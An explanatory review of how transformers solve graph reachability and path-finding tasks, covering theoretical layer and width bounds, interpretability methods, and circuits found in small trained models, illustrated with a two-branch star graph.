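# How transformers solve graph problems internally, and how the mechanism changes with model size

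## Graph tasks, transformers and the methods for looking inside them

A graph consists of nodes and edges, where each edge joins two nodes. Road networks, family trees and chains of logical rules all have this form. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Researchers train small transformers on graph problems, or give them to existing language models, to work out what the network computes between input and prediction. Graph problems suit this purpose because a short program can check every answer, and because researchers can generate as many new problems as training needs and make them harder by a known amount.

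### Graphs, paths and a two-branch example

A directed edge goes one way, from one node to another. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next, and its length is its number of edges. The distance between two nodes is the length of the shortest path between them, and the diameter of a graph is the largest such distance. The connectivity task is to decide whether a path exists between two given nodes; for directed graphs, many papers call this reachability. The path-finding task is to find the path itself, or only its first step. *Understanding Transformer reasoning capabilities via graph algorithms* (Sanford and Fatemi, 2024) classifies connectivity as a "global" task because the two nodes may be far apart. Counting the edges at one node is a "local" task because it needs only that node's neighbours.

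A star graph has a start node with several equally long branches, one of which ends at the goal. In a small example, the start node S has two branches, S-A1-A2-A3-A4 and S-B1-B2-B3-B4, with every edge pointing away from S. The goal is A4, so the correct next node after S is A1. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) proposed star graphs as a minimal test of planning.

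A transformer has no special input for graphs, so the experimenter writes the edges out as tokens, the discrete units in which the network takes its input. Sanford and Fatemi give every node ID one token and every edge a pair of tokens, and put the query at the end. Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, write a four-edge graph as `1 2|2 3|3 1|2 4`, add `S 1, E 4` for the start and end nodes, and train the model to continue with `1 2 4`. In a similar format the two-branch graph, with its edges shuffled and the start and goal in last place, becomes:

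`B2 B3 | S A1 | A3 A4 | B1 B2 | S B1 | A1 A2 | B3 B4 | A2 A3 | S A4`

The letters are only for human readers. The model receives arbitrary numbers that change from one example to the next, perhaps these:

`36 20 | 17 42 | 29 11 | 8 36 | 17 8 | 42 5 | 20 3 | 5 29 | 17 11`

The correct output is 42. Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, permute the node IDs this way so that a label carries no information about a node's place in the graph. If the letters were left in, a model could solve the problem by matching A to A.

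Papers differ slightly in format and notation, which can cause mistakes when comparing them. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) omits the separators between the edge list, query and path to avoid confounding factors. Bachmann and Nagarajan measure a branch by its edges, so the example has a branch length of 4. In *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), G(d, l) denotes a graph with d branches of l nodes each, including the start node, so the same graph is G(2, 5).

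### Why no single edge gives the answer

Two edges leave S, one to A1 and one to B1. A1 and B1 each appear exactly twice in the randomly ordered edge list, once after S and once at the start of another edge. The goal A4 appears only once, next to A3, which is not a neighbour of S. Swapping the ends of two middle edges, so that A2 leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3, changes the correct answer from A1 to B1 but leaves every edge at S and A4 the same. Finding the correct answer therefore requires the whole chain from A4 back to S.

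Bachmann and Nagarajan describe two ways to solve the task. A model can follow every branch outward from the start and keep the one that ends at the goal. It can also begin at the goal and work backwards, which is called backward chaining. A4 has one incoming edge, from A3, which has one from A2, and so on to S, so the model never has to choose between edges. Backward chaining is somewhat harder on graphs where a node can have several incoming edges, because the backward search branches too.

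After the first step, the problem becomes much simpler. A1 has one outgoing edge, so a model that already has "S A1" in its output only needs to find the edge that begins with A1 and copy its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore call the first node the difficult token and the later ones easy. They found that models trained on star graphs with standard next-token prediction learn to predict the easy tokens but fail on the difficult one.

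Lookahead is the number of steps a model must search ahead before it can choose the correct next node. Saparov and colleagues define it as $L = \min\{|P|, \max_i |S_i|\}$, where P is the path from start to goal and the $S_i$ are the other paths from the start that share no other node with P. In the two-branch graph both lengths are 4, so the lookahead is 4. The definition takes the minimum because a wrong branch can end early. If B1 had no outgoing edge, a model could discard it after one step and pick A1 without tracing the path to A4, so the lookahead would be 1.

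That kind of elimination is still correct reasoning, whereas a shortcut is a rule that scores well on the training graphs and fails on others. Saparov and colleagues point out that plain star graphs encourage shortcuts, because the start is the only node without an incoming edge and every other node has exactly one. They therefore attach an extra chain that leads into the start and add other nodes with several parents and children, so that counting the edges at a node no longer helps.

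The same task is also a minimal form of proof search. An edge from A to B corresponds to the rule "if A then B", the start to the given fact, and the goal to the statement to prove. In an example from Saparov and colleagues, Alice is a mammal and the task is to prove that she can shiver. Mammals have fur and are warm-blooded. Having fur leads only to shedding, while being warm-blooded leads to shivering. The correct next line of the proof is therefore that Alice is warm-blooded, and finding it requires looking two steps ahead. When Saparov and colleagues trained models on such sentences instead of number pairs, training went much the same way. The equivalence covers only rules with a single premise. Richer logics include these rules, so a model that cannot do this search is unlikely to find proofs in those logics, though being able to do it doesn't guarantee that it will.

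### What happens inside a transformer

Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers. From then on every token position carries its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, attention heads and a feed-forward block (also MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, the stream after layer ℓ is

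$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its addition. Because layers add and do not overwrite, one can split the final vector into the contributions of single components. From the vector at the last position the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, compares the query with the keys of other positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted values to the stream. In the two-branch example, a head could copy the identity of A3 into the position of the adjacent A4, so that one vector holds both ends of the edge. Gathering related tokens into one position like this is called token merging. The feed-forward block transforms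 the information at each position separately, so joining the edge A3-A4 to the edge A2-A3 requires attention. The number of layers limits how many such joins the model can make in sequence, but how many layers a four-step search requires is a theoretical question.

When the edges come in random order, it matters a good deal whether a model can attend to later positions. GPT-style models, also called decoder-only models, let each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. In the list above, A3-A4 comes before A2-A3, so the tokens of A3-A4 can't use information from A2-A3, though the reverse is possible. Saparov and colleagues removed this restriction in their main experiments for that reason, while Dai and colleagues kept the GPT-2 design. An algorithm that works in one kind of model may therefore not work in the other.

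A forward pass is a single run through all layers, and it produces one token. If that token has to be A1, the model must finish the search within the pass, which is called latent planning. Writing out intermediate steps (chain of thought) spreads the work over many passes. However, Saparov and colleagues note that to avoid every wrong turn, a model may still need to do a full search before it writes the first step.

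### A graph in the prompt and a graph in the weights

In the tasks so far, the input lists the graph's edges, which change with every example. An experimenter can instead train the model on the edges of one fixed graph until it memorizes them. The prompt then contains only a query.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, ran this second version on star graphs. Some training examples gave a node and asked for a neighbour, and together these covered every edge. Others gave the last node of a branch and asked for the whole path from the centre. The researchers then tested the model on branches whose full paths it had not seen in training. Models succeeded on very large star graphs stored in their weights, although the same models fail on small ones given in the prompt.

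Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the contrast with two forms of memory. In associative memory, each node u has an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, and a matrix W stores the edges, so that $\Phi(v)^\top W\,\Phi(u)$ is large only if an edge joins u and v. Getting from S to A4 then means applying the lookup four times, which is very hard to learn unless training rewards the steps in between. In geometric memory, the vectors encode the layout, so $\Phi(u)^\top\Phi(v)$ reflects how many steps separate two nodes, even two that never occurred together in training. The model can then pick whichever neighbour of S is closer to A4 in one comparison. It cannot do this when the graph is in the prompt, because node 42 may be next to the start in one example and at the end of a wrong branch in the next. No vector learned in training can reflect both positions, so a finding about one setting is poor evidence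 about the other.

In some published tasks, a correct answer may come from the prompt, from memory or from both. Dai and colleagues print a subgraph in each prompt but draw all their subgraphs from one larger backbone graph, and they found that their model could give correct backbone paths from the start and end nodes alone. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) makes the related point that tests that supply the edges assume the model can reason over a graph structure, while other work has found that models memorized patterns instead of learning transitive relations (if A leads to B and B to C, then A leads to C).

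### Methods for looking inside

A probe is a small model, often a single linear layer, that researchers train to predict some property from the network's activations, the vectors it computes on the way to its output. For example, one could train a probe on the vector at A2 to predict the distance to the goal, which is 2. If the probe succeeds on new graphs, the activations contain the distance in readable form, but the network may not use it. As Barez and colleagues stress, a vector can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A very flexible probe may also compute the distance itself, so researchers usually train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the property is absent, since the property may be present in a form too complicated for that probe. For more direct evidence that the network uses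 the property, researchers can delete the direction $w$ that the probe relies on, replacing each activation vector $h$ with $h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$, and see whether the network's answers get worse.

Activation patching directly tests whether an activation affects the model's answer. In the two-branch example, researchers run the model on the prompt with goal A4 and on a copy with goal B4, then repeat the first run with one activation replaced by its value from the second. They usually measure the effect with a logit difference, here the logit of A1 minus that of B1. If the difference drops sharply, the activation carries information the answer depends on. Patching locates this information but doesn't show how the network uses it. For instance, swapping the goal token's initial vector flips the answer in any model that solves the task, so this result reveals nothing about how the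 model searches. A weak effect is also ambiguous, because another component may carry the same information. Path patching applies the same test to single connections between components.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that together carry out a computation. The standard example is the induction circuit. One attention head writes each token's identity into the next position, and a later head uses this information to find what followed the current token earlier in the sequence and copy it. A similar circuit would handle the easy steps of the star task, where the model has to find the edge beginning with A1 and copy A2. To test whether a circuit explains a behaviour, researchers check that the behaviour breaks without it (necessity) and survives when everything outside it receives activations from a different prompt (sufficiency). Few small circuits pass both tests.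 Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of a behaviour, so the model may also use a second mechanism that the paper doesn't describe.

Single neurons in a feed-forward block often respond to several unrelated things, so a circuit built from whole blocks can be hard to interpret. A transcoder is a substitute trained to reproduce the block's output from its input, using many more features than the block has neurons, with only a few active at a time. It computes the feature activations $z = \sigma(W_{in}h + b_{in})$ from the block's input $h$, then approximates the block's output as $W_{out}z + b_{out}$. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature also contributes to the outputs of all later feed-forward blocks. Features tend to be easier to label than neurons, but they are part of the transcoder, which only approximates the original model. In one 18-layer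 language model, replacing all feed-forward blocks with cross-layer transcoders preserved the top prediction on only about half of the test prompts.

An attribution graph, which is unrelated to the graph in the prompt, shows which features contributed to one prediction and how strongly each feature affected the next. To build it, researchers run the substitute model on a single prompt, add correction terms for whatever the transcoders miss, and hold the attention weights fixed at their original values. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. Attribution graphs are useful for generating hypotheses, which patching can then test. Because the attention weights are fixed, an attribution graph shows what information passed from one edge in the prompt to another, but not why the attention head linked those two edges. This is a serious limitation for studying graph search,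 where choosing which edges to link may well be most of the computation.

The choice of method for a given model depends on how much compute the method needs. The procedure that Saparov and colleagues built on activation patching needs $L n^2 m F$ forward passes for L layers, n tokens, m examples and F altered input features. A six-layer model with an 18-token version of the two-branch problem and 27 features (nine labels and eighteen positions) would need about 52,000 passes for one example. Transcoders need a lot of compute for training before the analysis can begin. Barez and colleagues cite roughly 3,844 GPU-hours to train a full cross-layer set for Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters.

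### What "scale" and "difficulty" refer to

Depth is the number of layers, which run one after another. Width is the length of the vector at each position. The parameter count grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so two models of equal size can have very different numbers of layers. Training data and pretraining, meaning earlier training on general text, are separate factors from model size. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* cites findings that a larger model helps more on tasks that depend on knowledge and more data helps more on tasks that depend on reasoning.

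Papers that report on "scale" often change only one of these, or several at once. Dai and colleagues compare widths of 96 and 192. In one series of experiments, Saparov and colleagues keep the model at 8 layers and width 16 while increasing the size of the graphs. Sanford and Fatemi found that transformers of about 60 million parameters, trained on graph tasks, beat prompted PaLM 2 models many times their size. The two groups also differ in training data and input format, so the result cannot isolate the effect of size. Sanford and Fatemi also distinguish capacity (what some setting of the weights could compute) from learnability (whether training finds that setting with a reasonable number of examples). Adding layers may raise a model's capacity without making it more likely to learn the search.

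Difficulty splits up in the same way. Changes to the two-branch graph affect its measures differently:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Branches | Lookahead | Chance of a correct guess at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches of length 4 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| With a third branch of length 4 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 1/3 |
| With both branches at length 8 | 17 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 1/2 |
| With an added edge from A1 to A4 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

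The last row shows that higher density, meaning more edges relative to the number of nodes, tends to reduce the lookahead because extra edges create shorter routes. Larger graphs don't necessarily require deeper search. When Saparov and colleagues generated random graphs of 41 nodes, the lookahead was typically 1 or 2 and almost never exceeded 6. A model can therefore score well on such graphs, whatever their size, with hardly any search.

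## What theory says about layers, width and path length

A model that extends its search by one edge per layer needs four layers to get from S to A4 in the two-branch graph, and 100 layers for a branch of length 100. A transformer can use far fewer layers, because one layer can join two path segments that earlier layers have already found.

### Joining path segments

Suppose the model stores, for every node u, the set $R_r(u)$ of nodes that lie at most r steps from u. Any path of at most 2r steps splits at some middle node w into two pieces of at most r steps each, so

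$$R_{2r}(u) = \bigcup_{w \in R_r(u)} R_r(w).$$

A single layer can carry out this update if the position for u attends to the position of every w in its set and adds up the sets stored there. In the two-branch graph, the set for A1 starts as {A1, A2}. The first update adds A3 and the second adds A4. The set for B1 never contains A4, so a model that compares the two sets can pick A1. After t updates the sets cover $2^t$ steps, so ten updates cover 1,024. This method is called path merging, and Saparov and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in small trained models.

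The update requires every position to be able to read from every other. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, contrast this with message-passing graph neural networks, which send information only along the edges of the input graph. For such a network of depth L and width m to decide whether part of a graph with N edges is connected, $L\sqrt{m}$ must grow roughly as $N^{1/4}$ or faster. A transformer avoids this requirement but has to store the sets. A set drawn from N nodes can take N bits at every position, so width matters as well as depth.

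### Logarithmic depth and its assumptions

Sanford and colleagues derive their depth bound from massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of computer clusters. In each round, many machines with small memories compute separately and then exchange messages. A transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate R rounds. Such a cluster can find the connected components of an undirected graph in $O(\log D)$ rounds, where D is the largest diameter of any component, so a transformer can do it in $O(\log D)$ layers. Its width only has to grow as $N^\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ can be any positive constant, however small.

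The proof allows the feed-forward blocks and the query, key and value maps to compute any function of a single vector, and limits only the communication between positions. Numbers have on the order of log N bits. The O-notation leaves out a constant factor, so the theorem doesn't give a layer count for a nine-node graph.

Clusters can also imitate transformers, which gives a lower bound on layers that depends on an unproven conjecture. The conjecture is that a cluster needs on the order of log N rounds to tell a single cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes. If a narrow transformer could decide connectivity in far fewer than log D layers, a cluster could imitate it and tell the cycles apart in far fewer rounds.

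Sanford and colleagues give an exact layer count for a simpler task called k-hop, in which the model repeats the lookup of an induction circuit k times, each time starting from the token it has just found. A GPT-style transformer of constant width can do this in $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers. Tracing A4 back to A1 takes three hops, so three layers would be enough if the list showed every edge in reverse and in an order where each hop led to an earlier position. A shuffled edge list doesn't guarantee that order.

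Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, use ordinary feed-forward blocks instead of arbitrary functions. Their model repeats a block of middle layers about log n times on an input of length n, so the same weights work for inputs of every length. The model is still idealized: attention splits evenly among the positions with the highest score, each layer can ignore chosen parts of the residual stream, and precision grows with log n. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve connectivity for graphs of all sizes, but it can do so up to some size. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs of 128 nodes and 80 layers for graphs of 2.1 billion.

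These two figures imply two layers for each doubling of the number of nodes, plus a fixed overhead of about 18. The two-branch graph has nine nodes, which takes four doublings starting from one, so the construction would use about 26 layers. Most of that is overhead, and a model built only for small graphs may need far fewer layers. The construction also shows only that suitable weights exist at a given depth, so a particular 32-layer language model may well fail on much smaller graphs.

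Connectivity is harder when edges have a direction. Sanford and Fatemi sort graph tasks into classes by the size of transformer they require, with N as the number of nodes plus edges. Retrieval tasks, such as counting edges or checking whether a given edge exists, need one layer and a width of order log N. Undirected connectivity is a parallelizable task, which needs logarithmic depth and a width of $N^\epsilon$. A single layer could solve it only if its width times its number of heads grew about as fast as N. Directed reachability and shortest path are search tasks, for which the logarithmic-depth construction has a width of $N^{1/2+\epsilon}$. At N = 1,000,000, the square root of N is 1,000, while $N^{0.1}$, the example of a small width in Sanford and Fatemi's plain-language account, is about 4. It is partly open whether search tasks need the extra width. In particular, nobody knows whether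 a narrow model could solve them with blank tokens added to its input as working space.

The two-branch graph is directed, so deciding whether A1 leads to A4 is a directed search task. Most of the exact results concern undirected graphs, where the problem is easier.

### Why L layers can reach 3^L steps

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact number instead of an order of growth, but for a simpler model. This model, a disentangled transformer, has no feed-forward blocks, and each layer appends its output to the existing vectors instead of adding it to them. Each node has one token, and the input is the adjacency matrix A of an undirected graph, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins i and j or if i = j. $(A^k)_{ij}$ counts the walks of k steps from i to j. Because every node has an edge to itself, a walk can stay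 in place, so this entry is positive exactly when i and j are at most k steps apart.

The model starts from $h_0 = [I, A]$, where I is the identity matrix, and layer ℓ computes

$$h_\ell = \left[h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(h_{\ell-1}W_\ell h_{\ell-1}^\top\right)h_{\ell-1}\right].$$

The output is the sum of all n-column blocks of $h_L$. Set every weight matrix $W_\ell$ to the identity. No entry is then negative, so the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) changes nothing. Apart from the factor 1/n, the first layer appends

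$$h_0h_0^\top h_0 = (I + A^2)[I, A] = [I + A^2,\ A + A^3].$$

The first layer raises the highest power of $A$ from 1 to 3. In general, a layer turns a block containing $A^m$ into one containing $A^m (A^m)^\top A^m = A^{3m}$, because $A$ is symmetric for an undirected graph. The highest power is 9 after two layers, 27 after three and $3^L$ after $L$. An output entry is positive exactly when the two corresponding nodes are at most $3^L$ steps apart, so the model answers correctly on every graph whose components have a diameter of at most $3^L$.

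Concretely, the attention score between nodes i and k in this step is positive if some third node lies within m steps of both, so i and k can be up to 2m steps apart. Node i then receives k's list of all nodes within m steps, which gives it information about nodes up to 3m steps away.

Ye and colleagues also prove that this limit is tight if all weights are nonnegative. On at least $(7/3)\cdot 3^L + 2$ nodes, any such model fails on some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$. If the weights sometimes produce a positive score for two nodes in different components, only a few nodes are responsible for that error, so one can build a graph that keeps them and has a separate path of length $3^L + 1$. Without negative weights, nothing later in the model can cancel the error. If the weights never produce such a score, the distance information travels grows by at most a factor of three per layer, so two nodes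 $3^L + 1$ steps apart get a score of zero.

The theorem doesn't rule out that negative weights extend the range, since they could cancel false positives, but in practice they don't seem to. Ye and colleagues trained disentangled models without restricting the signs of the weights. With two layers, the models were at least 99 percent accurate only for pairs within 9 steps, and with three layers, only for pairs within 27. A standard two-layer transformer was also limited to 9 steps.

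The bound applies to the two-branch graph only if its edges are treated as undirected. The farthest pair is then A4 and B4, 8 steps apart, so two layers are enough but one is not. The width in this construction is $2^{L+1}n$, or 72 for nine nodes and two layers. However, B1 is now also connected to A4 through S, so knowing which nodes are connected no longer helps to choose between A1 and B1. It would help only if S were removed first, leaving two separate chains of length 3, which one layer can tell apart.

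### Depth-first search and look-ahead

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies depth-first search on directed graphs. This algorithm follows edges to unvisited nodes until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another branch. The model writes every move as a token, including the moves back, so the search takes place in the output rather than inside one forward pass.

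Even the basic step from a node to its only child takes a lot of resources with one layer. In the edge `S A1`, the two labels sit at separate positions, and the vector at A1 initially contains no information about S. An attention head therefore can't match S to A1 as the end of its edge. A single attention layer computes weighted sums over positions, so the last position has to gather enough information about all the edges to compute the answer by itself.

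Ma and Sojoudi make this precise with a two-player problem. Alice has M secret bits and encodes each in the end node of one of M edges. Bob chooses which of these edges starts at the query node. If the model always finds the right end node, Bob can recover any bit he likes from what the attention heads collect at Alice's positions, so that information must amount to on the order of M bits. With H heads, width d and p-bit numbers, this gives

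$$H\,d\,p = \Omega(M),$$

or $\Omega(N^2)$ for dense graphs of N nodes. The product Hdp, which they call representation size, measures how many bits one layer can deliver to one position. It isn't the number of parameters, which is of order $N^2$ in their two-layer model as well. For graphs with about as many edges as nodes, such as star graphs, the bound is only of order N. The theorem also requires at least $3\lceil\sqrt{M}\rceil + 1$ nodes. With eight edges that makes ten, so the two-branch graph is one node too small for it.

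A second layer removes the problem. The first layer copies each token's label into the next position, so the vector at A1 also contains S (a case of token merging). In the second layer, one head finds the edges that start at the current node and raises the score of their end nodes. It also subtracts every node already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the parent, the node the search first came from. The model then moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise goes back to the parent. This requires a constant number of heads, a width of 4N + 3 and about log N bits of precision, for a representation size of $O(N \log N)$. That is close to the minimum, since recording which nodes the search has visited requires N bits.

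At S, the two-layer model scores A1 and B1 equally. It reaches A4 in four tokens if it picks A1, but needs twelve if it picks B1, where it goes down the wrong branch and back up before starting on the right one. It always finds the goal, but it still has to guess the difficult token, the first node after S.

Transformers with more layers can find a path to a goal by looking ahead. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for every k ≥ 3, some k-layer transformer checks before each move which unvisited children can reach the goal in at most $2^{k-3}$ steps. It moves to such a child if one exists and otherwise uses ordinary depth-first search. Counting the step to the child, it looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead. The first layer combines the two endpoints of each edge, the second collects direct neighbours, each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the range, and the last one chooses the move. A child that passes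 the check need not lie on the shortest path. The construction lets positions attend to later ones, so it does not carry over directly to GPT-style models.

In the two-branch graph, A1 is three steps from A4. Four layers check only two steps beyond the child, so the model needs five layers, which check four steps.

### Why one rate doubles and the other triples

In Ye and colleagues' construction, an attention head's query, key and value each hold a list of nodes within m steps, so one layer triples the range to 3m. In Ma and Sojoudi's, the query and value hold such lists, but the key holds only the name of the node where an edge starts. The key therefore adds no distance, and one layer doubles the range to 2m. A path of 1,000 steps takes ten layers with doubling and seven with tripling.

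The tripling also relies on the graph being undirected. In a directed graph, $A^m(A^m)^\top$ links any two nodes that can reach a common third node. For example, A2 and A3 both reach A4, so A3 would copy A2's list and wrongly count A2 as reachable. A directed model could avoid this, and still triple its range, by storing in each node's key which nodes lead to it. Ma and Sojoudi give no upper limit for k layers, so their formula is a guaranteed minimum.

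The layer counts for the two-branch graph are hard to compare because the results use different measures of size or distance:

| Result | What the bound measures | Value in the two-branch graph | Layers that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanford and colleagues, components | Largest diameter, arrows ignored | 8 | Order of log 8, constant not given |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Number of nodes | 9 | About 26 |
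| Ye and colleagues | Largest diameter, arrows ignored | 8 | 2 |
| Ma and Sojoudi, look-ahead | Steps from the correct child to the goal, along the arrows | 3 | 5 |

The gap between two layers and five mostly reflects the difference in tasks. Ye and colleagues' model is given every node's neighbours directly and only has to report which pairs are connected. Ma and Sojoudi's model has to assemble the edges from separate tokens, account for their direction and choose a move.

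### Trading depth for width or for written steps

A wider model may need fewer layers. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) finds that at constant depth, a width proportional to the size of the graph is necessary and sufficient for connectivity on dense graphs. The same holds for detecting cycles of a fixed length. But Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that width would have to grow faster than any polynomial to make up for missing depth.

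The theories probably disagree because they make different assumptions about what a feed-forward block can compute. Sanford and colleagues point out that if a block can compute any function of its vector, a model of width N can gather the whole input in one vector and solve the problem there. Real feed-forward blocks have limited size, so this result does not show that a wide, shallow language model can search large graphs.

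Chain of thought can also substitute for depth, but it requires many written tokens. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to solve the k-hop task unless it is very wide, whereas a transformer with about $\log_2 k$ layers can solve it without writing any. For connectivity, Merrill and Sabharwal show that the number of written steps must grow faster than log n.

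Chain of thought takes many steps partly because the model must commit to one token at each step. In continuous chain of thought, the model feeds its output vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token. This vector can be a sum of several node vectors, so it can hold several search frontiers at once. In the two-branch graph, the first vector could combine A1 and B1, the next A2 and B2, and the fourth would include A4. According to Ma and Sojoudi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proved that two-layer transformers can learn directed reachability this way. Ma and Sojoudi contrast this with their own model, which searches one branch at a time. A sum of frontiers alone would show that S leads to A4, but not through which child. To choose A1, a model would have to keep the branches separate or search backwards from the goal.

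### From possible weights to learned weights

Most of these theorems show what a transformer can compute, not whether it can learn to do so. For their two-layer model, Ma and Sojoudi also prove that gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, finds the query and key weights of the second layer. The training graphs all have the same shape, a short chain leading to a node with several dead-end children, and include every possible relabelling of the nodes. This symmetry reduces the trainable matrices to eight numbers. The weights that favour unvisited children grow as 2 log t with training time t, and those that favour going back grow as log t, so the model comes to favour moving forward whenever that is possible. The loss on any directed graph with the same number of nodes N eventually shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-(N-1)/N}$.

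Their experiments with N = 16 agree closely with the theory. On 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs, the loss for steps back to the root fell with an exponent of −0.9375, exactly the predicted −15/16. The model handled most states correctly from about t = 40, but it didn't handle nodes with an edge back to their own parent correctly until about t = 20,000.

The proof fixes much of the model in advance, including the first layer and the second layer's value and output matrices. If all trainable entries start with the same value, the backtracking head may never become active. The result also doesn't cover the extra layers that double the look-ahead, so it gives no reason to expect training to find them.

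The experimental evidence that training can find a doubling algorithm is better for the simpler k-hop task. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers and 500,000 to 5 million parameters. Models with four layers handled up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate hops in the theoretical construction. Sanford and colleagues have no theory of why training succeeds here. Merrill and Sabharwal also found that trained models needed about the depth their theory predicts, but they tested this on regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with finite memory can recognize), not graphs.

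In Sanford and Fatemi's experiments on graph connectivity, a 60-million-parameter transformer had greater capacity than a message-passing network but needed more data to use it. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raised the transformer's accuracy from 92.9 to 98.0 percent and the network's from 94.0 to 94.4 percent.

A model can reach high accuracy on the training distribution by using a shortcut. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs, and the models were almost perfect on new graphs of this kind. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, the models almost never correctly judged whether every pair of nodes was connected. The longest distance in such a chain is 9, the most two layers can handle, and adding layers did not help. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to training graphs whose paths were too long for the model,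 which rewarded it for judging connectivity by node degree.

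## Circuits found by intervention in small trained models

A theorem that suitable weights exist doesn't show which method a trained model uses. Two groups worked out the methods used by small transformers that find paths almost without error. They mainly changed activations or attention weights and measured the effect on the answer. One model traces the path backwards from the goal, mostly one edge per layer. The other stores sets of reachable nodes and joins them.

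### Backward chaining in trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a GPT-style model with six layers, one attention head per layer, a width of 128 and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt lists the 15 edges of a random binary tree with 16 nodes, followed by a leaf as the goal and then the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees. Memorization can't explain this, because the training set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible trees.

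The two-branch graph is also a binary tree, though smaller than the ones in training. In a similar format it becomes:

`A3 A4 , B3 B4 , A2 A3 , B2 B3 , A1 A2 , B1 B2 , S A1 , S B1 | A4 : S`

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analysed only lists ordered from the leaves up to the root. Each node has one token for starting an edge and another for ending one, so the model can identify the node's role from the token alone. The model predicts at the last position, which holds S.

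In layer 1, the attention head copies the start of each edge into the position of its end. The position of A4 in the edge list then holds both A3 and A4, an example of token merging. The same head copies the goal A4 into the final position. In layer 2, the head at the final position finds the edge that ends at A4 and copies its start, A3. Layer 3 does the same with A3 and copies A2, layer 4 copies A1, and layer 5 copies S. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. They are induction heads in reverse, finding what came before a token instead of what followed it.

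With six layers, the chain can cover at most five edges, because layer 1 only prepares the lookup. When the root is four edges from the goal, as in this example, the head in layer 6 no longer acts as a deduction head.

The evidence for layer 1 comes from probes. A linear probe on the end position of an edge identified the edge with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.11 before the layer and 1.00 after it. At the start position, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, since the causal mask stops that position from attending to the token after it. The score of a probe for the goal at the path positions rose from 0.03 to 1.00. The weights are consistent with these results. The layer 1 head matches position numbers, so each edge end attends to the token just before it, and the layer 2 head matches node labels. The feed-forward blocks make the same calculation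 from the weights unworkable for later layers.

To test those layers, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. It replaces an activation with one from a different input that should, according to the hypothesis, carry the same information. For layer 3 in the two-branch graph, one would take another tree in which A2 also lies two edges above the goal, and insert the layer 3 head's output from there. If the head passes on only the identity of A2, the prediction should stay the same. The score is

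$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}},$$

where each L is a test loss and $L_{\text{random}}$ belongs to a model that gives every token the same logit. A score of 1 means that the replacement did no damage.

The score was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the first four layers still fitted the hypothesis, but replacing the outputs of the last two, layers 5 and 6, made the model confidently wrong, so those layers must be doing something else there.

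### Partial paths in spare positions

If both branches had seven edges and the goal were A7, five lookups would reach back only to A2, one node short of the answer. The model handles such cases by running the same backward search in parallel at other positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. These positions hold commas, or tokens whose information the model has already copied elsewhere, so the model can use them as working memory.

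Suppose layer 1 copies A4 into one of these registers. Layers 2 to 4 then add A3, A2 and A1 to it, while the final position goes from A7 to A6, A5 and A4. The two partial paths now share A4, so in the last two layers the final position can copy the register's path and obtain A1.

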